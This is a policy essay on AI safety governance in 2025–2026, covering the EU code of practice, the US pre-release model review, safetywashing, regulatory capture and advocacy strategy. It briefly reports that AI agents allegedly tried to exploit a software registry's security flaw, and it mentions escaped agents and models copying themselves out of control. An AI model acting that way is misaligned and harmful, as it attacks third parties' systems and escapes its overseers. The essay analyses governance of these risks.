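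Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

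Even if the researchers are right, OpenAI may not have had to report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disrupted infrastructure, and an attempted break-in may cause none of these. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to go further, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions where the two conflict. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office.

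By early December the AI Office had apparently not fined any company under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and formal requests are a normal first step. In those requests, the office is asking about stolen weights, outside testing and escaped agents, all of which concerned the drafters.

Others want the office to ask about different things. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that it should not waste its energy on "niche concerns" and should follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, feared the opposite, that cyberattacks and loss of control would take up all its resources. The office has about 40 people working on safety, so it can't satisfy everyone, and the cases it chooses will decide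 which parts of the code matter in practice.

### How the code compares with a statute and a company promise

The code has proved harder to weaken than a company's promise. Anthropic could remove its pause commitment with its board's approval, but a signatory that wants to loosen its framework must keep it at or above the state of the art, explain the change and send the revised framework to the AI Office within five business days. A signatory could leave the code, but Article 55 would still apply, and officials would want to know what had replaced the old safeguards.

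The code is more detailed than California's SB 53 and easier to update, but it provides less legal certainty. A developer can satisfy the Californian law with a vague framework, while a signatory to the code has to define risk tiers, apply safety margins and show its test results. The Commission can organise a revision of the code without a new vote in Parliament. However, California can sue a company that breaks its own framework, whereas the Commission has to show that a signatory's failure also breaches the Act. A company could also contest the code's more ambitious measures in court on the grounds Meta gave for refusing to sign.

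Weak enforcement is probably a greater danger than repeal. President Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with a signature, but removing Article 55 would take a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states. When the EU reopened the Act in 2026, it left the article unchanged. Enforcement is more vulnerable because the Commission also negotiates with the United States over trade. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, warned in Bertuzzi's report that the American government might treat action against AI companies as an attack on its commercial interests. If the Commission gave in to such pressure, it could accept weak Model Reports and put off difficult cases without changing the code. Outsiders might not notice for years, because the full reports are confidential.

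## Pre-release review by the US government in 2026

President Trump's administration revoked Biden's reporting duty on its first day. In 2026 it went further than Biden had by starting to review some of the most advanced American models before public release. The idea dates from 2023, when Markus Anderljung's group and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licences for powerful AI models.

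### The licensing proposals of 2023

When Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to propose two or three reforms. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts to check the results.

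The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, suggested a review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. A developer would have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and an agency could recall the model later. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, and Altman replied that he wanted one for much more powerful future systems, not for the models of 2023. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he added that companies should publish their test results and that a broad range of experts should help update the standards.

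Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a fuller and more cautious scheme. Safety experts, academics, consumer representatives and others would first write standards, and the public could comment on them. Developers would assess each model's risks before release and let outside experts check the assessment. The result would determine whether they could release the model freely, only with safeguards, or not at all. A regulator could enforce the standards through fines or, for the riskiest models, require a licence for wide release. The regulator might also require a licence for development, because a thief could steal a model, or a company could use it internally, before its release.

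Anderljung and colleagues thought licences would be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that a regulator with too few experts might come to depend on the companies it supervised, and that regulation can strengthen the largest firms. Among other remedies, they proposed involving many interest groups in writing the rules and making former regulators wait before working for the industry. They did not say which agency should be the regulator.

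Altman, the idea's most famous supporter, then stopped supporting it. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged Congress to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

### Mythos and the administration's change of course

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. It gave the model to 50 organisations to find and repair flaws in their software. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70. Officials cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The officials were therefore trying to influence who could use a model before any order or law gave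 them a procedure for doing so.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two meetings with companies and trade groups in late April. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The day after that report, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with three more companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

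Politico published a leaked draft of an executive order on May 22. The text Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). One important change reduced the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

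### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

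The rest of the procedure is voluntary. A company can ask whether a model in development is covered and, if it is, give the government access. The company and officials then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. For example, if a company plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on October 1, officials could begin testing it on September 1. From October, the banks could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals have access to the model.

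The 30 days in the order are a wait before trusted partners get a model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises press reports that described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no date for public release, doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves, and doesn't define a trusted partner.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might still use early access to impose "soft mandates" or obtain concessions from developers.

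### Anthropic's models go offline and OpenAI's launch waits

In June, Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public with additional safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another advanced Anthropic model. Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. The directive also ended public access in the United States, presumably because a model that anyone can use online also reaches people abroad. Both models became available again on July 1.

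OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it announced a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" instead, saying the government had requested it. It also told officials who the partners were. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes Altman calling this "bad news" and promising to work with the government on a general release as fast as possible. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day, 13 days after the preview.

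The government reviewed GPT-5.6 before finishing the framework for such reviews. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and neither side has explained what officials tested or why 13 days were enough.

### A framework that only participants may read

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

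Trump's order requires secrecy only for the hacking benchmark, but the government chose to keep the whole framework secret. Hiding the benchmark is reasonable because developers can train models to beat a test they know. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners or the deadline by which officials must decide.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part.

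Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to obtain the framework. A coalition from the left and right also called for its publication. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview. These developers have a particular interest in the rules because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

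In mid-September the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, who had proposed the medicine-style review in 2023, examined them and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that they revealed very little. The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement over the documents that month, but in early November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

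### How the review differs from the 2023 design

| | Proposals of 2023 | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that might have dangerous capabilities, identified at first by its training compute | A result above a secret threshold on tests of hacking ability |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, mass disinformation, loss of control | Cyberattacks, as far as the public record shows |
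| Who decides | A regulator with AI expertise; Altman wanted a new agency | The NSA director decides which models are covered; the Commerce Department and the White House intervened over releases |
| Published criteria | Yes, written with outside experts and the public | None |
| Appeal | Not a focus of the proposals, though US courts can usually review a licensing decision | No known procedure; the order creates no enforceable rights |
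| Legal basis | New legislation, since licences would be compulsory | An executive order that cites no particular statute, and export-control law |

Who writes the rules may matter as much as the change in the risks they cover. In their 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues wanted academics and consumer representatives involved, partly to keep companies from capturing the regulator. Trump's order requires officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and, as Just Security points out, names no other group. OpenAI, whose employees helped write the white paper, still has access to the people who decide, but most of the independent researchers who worked on it do not.

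### What the originators contributed, and what Mythos would have caused anyway

The originators' influence is clearest in the order's vocabulary. The NSA now applies the term "frontier model" to models that do well on hacking tests. The procedure also resembles the design for dangerous-capability evaluations that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023.

The use of trusted partners also has a precedent in the white paper. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that AI could help defenders more than attackers if defenders found and fixed flaws first, and that society might benefit from using such models for defense. They were drawing on an older custom in cybersecurity, in which researchers tell a software maker about a flaw and keep it secret until the maker has fixed it, so security officials could have thought of early access for defenders without reading about AI safety.

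The government also had experienced staff at CAISI, which had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Both companies therefore knew how to give officials an unreleased model, which probably made the review quicker to organise. CAISI's experience mattered less for the tests themselves, because the administration gave the leading role to the NSA, which has its own hacking specialists.

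The originators probably made their largest contribution inside the companies. Anthropic tested Mythos, recognised that it was dangerous and limited its release before the government asked for anything. A company without such tests might have sold the model to everyone, and officials might have learned what it could do from the first serious attacks.

Once officials knew about Mythos, they would probably have acted even if nobody had proposed licences in 2023. The administration had rejected the originators' arguments for 15 months, then changed course within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. It also responded only to hacking, the danger Mythos had revealed. If the white paper had persuaded officials, they would probably have included biological weapons and loss of control as well. Mythos therefore explains why the government acted and focused on hacking, while the originators' work helps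 explain why the warning came early and why officials chose testing before release. This is roughly what Haas's account of expert influence predicts for a crisis.

### Four readings of the review

The review carries a threat that voluntary testing had always lacked, because after June 12 a company had to take seriously the possibility that the government would remove a dangerous model from the market. At least for cyberattacks, the NSA also has the expertise that Anderljung's group considered essential. A few weeks of early access could let hospitals and banks repair their software. But no public evidence shows that the review of GPT-5.6 found a flaw or led OpenAI to fix one. The review's scope is also narrow. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking, and the AI Now Institute reports that the leaked details seem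 to leave out many of the main AI safety concerns.

The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, based on the sequence of events. Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his Commerce Department took a company's best models offline ten days later, and OpenAI, the next company to launch, waited for official approval. OpenAI may have agreed freely, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

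"Licensing without law" is too strong a description of the June 12 directive, because export controls have a basis in statute, but it fits OpenAI's case better. Before the directive, Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit for AI models unless Congress had authorised one. A request that a company dares not refuse has much the same effect as a permit, but gives the company no formal decision to challenge. The company also lacks the requirements that a licence applicant could read.

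Some critics see the review mainly as a way to reward friends and punish enemies. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when the company tried to negotiate limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk. With secret criteria, officials could approve one company's model and delay a rival's without explaining why. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. Just Security expects the largest companies to welcome such an arrangement because it gives them privileged access and keeps smaller competitors out. One law firm was already advising clients to contact agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status.

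These critics have shown that the system could be abused, but not that it has been. Mythos could attack widely used software, so the government had a reason to restrict it unrelated to the dispute. Officials restored both models in less than three weeks, also delayed OpenAI, and included Anthropic among the companies that could see the framework. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. There is more direct evidence that smaller developers are excluded, since the large companies have read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

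Alternatively, the review may change little. Companies may decline to take part, industry helped cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, and a later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos on its own, and OpenAI lost only 13 days. Just Security acknowledged that the order might "come to nothing", like many of Trump's initiatives. The text of the order strongly supports this view, but the government's removal of two leading models from the market in June 2026 counts against it. The review's effect depends largely on whether companies believe the government would do so again.

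The evidence from June and July best supports reading the review as a form of licensing, though it comes from only two companies. Since August, outsiders haven't been able to tell whether officials are applying consistent tests, bargaining with each developer or mostly leaving them alone. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a way to make this easier to judge. The NSA now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so federally funded research centres that take no money from developers would check its assessments. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The benchmark could stay classified and the government would keep the final decision, but the changes would restore independent scrutiny and published criteria, which were both part of the 2023 design.

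## Arguments over whether wide adoption empties safety ideas

All nine sets of rules that the think tank CSIS compared in 2026 call for a published safety framework, which no AI company had before September 2023. Supporters can count this as a success. Sceptics argue that an idea tends to lose its substance as more organisations adopt it. One of their arguments comes from the sociology of schools and hospitals.

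### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many rules and departments that hardly affect their daily work. They start with organisations whose results outsiders can't easily judge. Nobody can inspect a high-school graduate the way a customer can inspect a car, so a school earns trust and money by having what people expect of a school, such as certified teachers and an approved curriculum. These can get in the way of teaching, for example when the official curriculum doesn't suit the pupils. The school can satisfy outsiders and still do its work by separating its official structure from its teaching, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The curriculum stays on paper, teachers do what seems sensible, and inspections become ceremonial because a real one would expose the gap.

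AI safety fits the first premise well, because a year without a catastrophe may be due to good safeguards or good luck. A company that publishes a framework gains legitimacy at once, whether or not its engineers change anything. On this theory, organisations in one industry should have similar formal structures and quite different practices. The agreement that CSIS found fits the prediction of similar structures, and xAI fits the prediction of different practices, since its published policy seems to have no link to its release decisions.

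Meyer and Rowan also noticed that American federal officials preferred to evaluate state and city programmes rather than their own. CAISI's record is slightly similar, since it published a long evaluation of Chinese models but few of its other results.

The same paper contains a reply to the decoupling argument. Meyer and Rowan place organisations on a scale according to how clearly outsiders can evaluate their results, and add that an organisation can move along it. Outsiders can evaluate tests of hacking ability fairly clearly, so a company would find it harder to fake progress there than on loss of control. Meyer and Rowan also observe that people who publicly support a formal structure often commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". Anthropic's staff, for instance, built better classifiers because the company's policy required them. The paper is theory with illustrations,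 so it can explain why a framework might be hollow, but it can't show how hollow a particular one is.

### Safetywashing and what safety benchmarks measure

"Safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of advertising small environmental gestures to distract from pollution. Writers on AI safety forums were using the word by 2022. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) apply it to improvements in general capability that a developer presents as advances in safety. Unlike decoupling, in which a company's work doesn't change, safetywashing means giving a new label to work the company would have done anyway.

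Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, measured how easily common safety benchmarks (standard scored tests) allow this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation between models.

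Next they ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. The general tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability scores measures much the same thing as those tests. Ren and colleagues treated values below 0.4 as low.

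They examined about two dozen safety measures and concluded that around half closely tracked general capability. The table gives some of their results for chat models. A higher score on each benchmark means a safer model.

| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing models on tasks that are hard to check | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
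| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Fair treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | GCG | −0.28 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

A company could raise its scores on the first four by training a larger model, then announce that it had made its models safer. More capable models did worse on the last two.

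The Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), shows how the confusion can arise. Suppose one model is 70 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time, while another is 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, on which lower is better, adds p × (1 − p) to the calibration error, where p is the share of correct answers. The first model scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, so the second looks much better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure without the added term.

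The paper also gives a small example of originators losing control of an idea. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with a clear right answer as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on the clear questions as a safety result. Ren and colleagues found that those scores correlated strongly with capability (0.77), and they observe that nobody enforces the instructions that come with a benchmark.

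Ren and colleagues' findings count less against the tests in safety frameworks and laws, because a dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to track capability. Safetywashing mainly threatens claims that a model is truthful or aligned. A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a property is unimportant. Ren and colleagues infer that such properties will probably improve as models get larger, so researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve. They tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed some of the figures.

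Another complaint, made in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, is that people who feared human extinction first called their cause "AI safety", and groups with smaller concerns then took over the name to borrow its intellectual authority. The British government instead narrowed its institute's scope in 2025, when it renamed the institute and excluded bias from its work.

### Regulatory capture

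*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), an article in the journal AI & Society, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The subject is technical, so officials depend on a few large companies for information, and the stakes seem high enough to justify strict rules. Large companies can then steer officials towards rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

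The companies do not need to persuade anyone that they are acting for the public good if sincere campaigners do it for them. In an old account of regulation, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported the ban because they would sell more. R Street, a free-market think tank, calls AI safety advocates the Baptists of AI policy.

Critics of industry have tried to count cases of capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps industry interference in regulation and governments' complicity in it. AIAL, the research group that published a summary of the work, reports 27 patterns of capture and 249 matching cases in 100 articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The count shows that journalists often described such behaviour, but not how often the behaviour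 changed a rule. A sample of articles about four contested events will also naturally contain a lot of lobbying.

The word "capture" also covers two opposite fears. *AI safety and regulatory capture* warns about rules that shut out small firms. The 17 policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed in 2024 worried mainly that industry would obtain weak rules or none. California's experience fits the experts' worry better. Legislators narrowed SB 1047 into SB 53 and exempted smaller companies from most of its duties, which seems unlikely to protect incumbents. The secret federal review of 2026, which left out most open-source developers, fits the first fear better.

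Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the Bletchley summit, replies that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that even challengers to the biggest firms were asking governments to intervene. An incumbent's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of capture on its own. Which firms the rule burdens and whether anyone besides the companies helped write it are more informative.

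### Whether a modest law blocks a stronger one

Some safety advocates fear that a legal minimum will become the maximum. Legislators rarely return to a subject soon, and a politician who has voted for one AI safety law can tell voters that the problem is under control. Companies have a reason to support a modest law, do only what it requires and oppose anything further. Federal preemption can make the minimum a legal maximum by barring states from requiring more.

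Safety groups in Washington acted on similar reasoning in 2026, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes it as a more enforceable federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with more money for CAISI, in exchange for preempting many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that, according to Leicht, hardly discussed the draft's effect on safety. Leicht thinks the groups believed the deal on offer would keep improving if they waited.

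Leicht liked the draft but concedes that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that other politicians may have learned that making a new AI safety proposal could lead the safety movement itself to run a hostile advertisement against them. If so, rejecting a modest law could use up political will too.

The state laws give some support to both sides. New York weakened its bill to match SB 53, as the pessimists would expect. But Illinois copied most of SB 53 nine months after Newsom signed it, and added the annual audit that California had dropped. Neither case is an ideal test, because legislators in New York and Illinois had not used any of their own political capital on SB 53. A better test will come when California's legislature has to decide whether to strengthen it.

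### The case for adoption

Defenders of wide adoption can accept that many adopters are insincere, because a shared rule may still change what companies do. A company that keeps a burdensome promise alone falls behind its rivals, but it loses much less if they must keep it too. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pause commitment, while the EU's code of practice still requires the company to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The agreement that CSIS found could also make later reform easier, since a legislature can add an audit or a deadline to a document that every large developer already writes. A shared rule helps only if it requires something specific, because a law that lets each company decide what to promise leaves most of the competitive pressure in place.

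Adoption also creates careers that depend on the rules. Meyer and Rowan use their theory to explain why forms last as well as why they become empty. They describe how organisations took on safety and pollution programmes, and the professions that went with them, after these issues became matters of law and public opinion. Illinois will soon need auditors of frontier developers, New York is setting up an office that the developers pay for, and the European AI Office already employs safety evaluators. Biden's reporting duty never acquired a comparable group, and few people defended it when Trump ended it. But a profession can also become attached to an empty procedure, since an auditor who earns a good living by checking that documents exist has little reason to ask for a harder job.

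Finally, a weak rule may give officials something to strengthen after a shock. CAISI could quickly extend its voluntary testing agreements to more companies after Mythos, although officials tightened only safety policy on hacking. Leicht adds in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that nobody should count on a useful warning. Support for nuclear power fell after the Three Mile Island accident, but AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", and the first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

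### What safety advocates should do next

In the same essay, written after the Paris summit of February 2025, Leicht argues that the methods of 2023 are obsolete. Safety advocates had succeeded by being the first experts to explain AI to politicians who knew they needed help. By 2025 the politicians believed they understood the subject, and an aide could find out in minutes which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. The movement also lacked ordinary political strength. Voters supported safety rules in polls but ranked other issues far higher. Republicans already associated the cause with Democrats, but Democrats had not adopted it. The rules were too costly to pass quietly with votes from both parties.

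Leicht warns against renaming "safety" as "security" without changing the policies, which he thinks officials will see through. He also warns against accepting what he calls poisoned wins, including state laws and the strict enforcement of surviving rules in Europe, because he thinks their failures would later discredit the movement.

Later events support Leicht's diagnosis better than his advice. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI fits the claim that experts no longer seem neutral. But the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and expanded its published work on loss of control. The state laws Leicht would have avoided are now the only binding American rules written for frontier developers, and one of them passed with broad bipartisan support. So far they have not produced the backlash he feared, though only California's has taken effect.

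Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* proposes three kinds of work for such periods. Advocates can try to raise interest with better arguments. They can accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risks while also serving another government aim. Whittlestone's examples include AI-assisted vaccine development, better government monitoring of AI capabilities and preparation for crises such as a wave of cyberattacks. Finally, advocates can write detailed plans now for use when an incident makes officials care.

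Whittlestone insists that the benefit to the other aim must be genuine, which answers part of Leicht's objection to rebranding. But a government could still keep only the part of the programme that serves its own aim, as American officials seem to have done with CAISI. Advocates who take this approach need some way to protect the rest.

In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) thinks such indirectness has been a mistake. Alfour devised the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a campaign group that tells lawmakers plainly that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and asks them to support binding regulation. In Alfour's experience, most lawmakers have never heard the argument, and persuading them is the easiest step once someone has explained it. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign.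 The group credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

Readers of the essay disputed how much this proves. One counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, about 5 percent of its 650 seats. Of five whom this reader looked up at random, only one seemed to have spoken about superintelligence. Another reader pointed out that a politician risks far less by signing a statement than by voting for a law that stops companies from making money. Alfour answered that experts had called the subject too extreme to raise with politicians and that the signatures proved them wrong, and this narrower claim seems right. It is still unknown whether blunt warnings lead to laws, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for opening with something other than extinction risk. It cites a Gallup poll of October 2025 in which 80 percent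 of Americans wanted safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly. Leicht would reply that few of them base their vote on the issue.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, broadly supports Alfour's position. The essay reports that American AI safety policy has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In 2023, industry took part in 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI, civil society in 12 and academics in one. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, one contained the word "takeover". The author describes refusing to sign a joint statement by about ten groups because it named no specific risk, although most of the groups had earlier signed a call for limits on dangerous AI.

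The essay also reports, more hopefully, that forty members of the US Congress had publicly discussed highly general AI or loss of control by mid-2026, and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months. If that continued, half of Congress would have done so by late 2027. But the author counts only about three members who would push for safety even if it hurt them politically.

The claim that ideas are no longer scarce is less convincing. The essay cites ratings by SaferAI, which assesses companies' risk management. The best company scores 35 percent, and a company that adopted every good practice found at its competitors would score 59 percent. Companies could close that gap with existing methods, which supports the author, but the remaining 41 points suggest that research still has much to supply. The author's think tank does the advocacy that the essay recommends, and the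 author discloses this interest.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public fear and anger into political action. Leicht makes a similar point about public support, but would rather have many separate organisations, each able to speak to a different political camp, than one large coalition.

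### Leaving or staying at the companies

For many originators and their colleagues, a job at an AI company is the most direct access they have left. In autumn 2026 several people questioned whether it was worth keeping. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of research on the initial training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was "acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

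By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Insiders' experience partly supports Bengio's advice. Many Anthropic employees cared about the pause commitment, and the company dropped it anyway. Alfour argues that safety departments suit employers because they give worried engineers something respectable to do other than warn the public. A resignation can also reach people whom a policy paper never would. Hopkins reports that Coxon's statement got 104 million views.

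The first argument for staying is that few people do this work. The CeSIA essay describes a scenario by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, close to the present situation, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. If that is roughly right, one departure removes about a tenth of a company's effort. Insiders also tested Mythos and recognised the danger before any official asked. The new state laws make some of these jobs more important, because a safety framework binds a company only to what its staff write in it. Most company researchers would lose their influence if they left, unlike Bengio, who can reach regulators through his seat on the European Commission's Scientific Panel.

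The better choice probably depends on the job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure slowed that work slightly, if at all, and did not directly weaken the safety teams. The effect of Robinson's departure is harder to judge. Someone at OpenAI still has to write the safety reports. California can fine the company for a false statement in one, but it can't make the next author as willing to object before a release.
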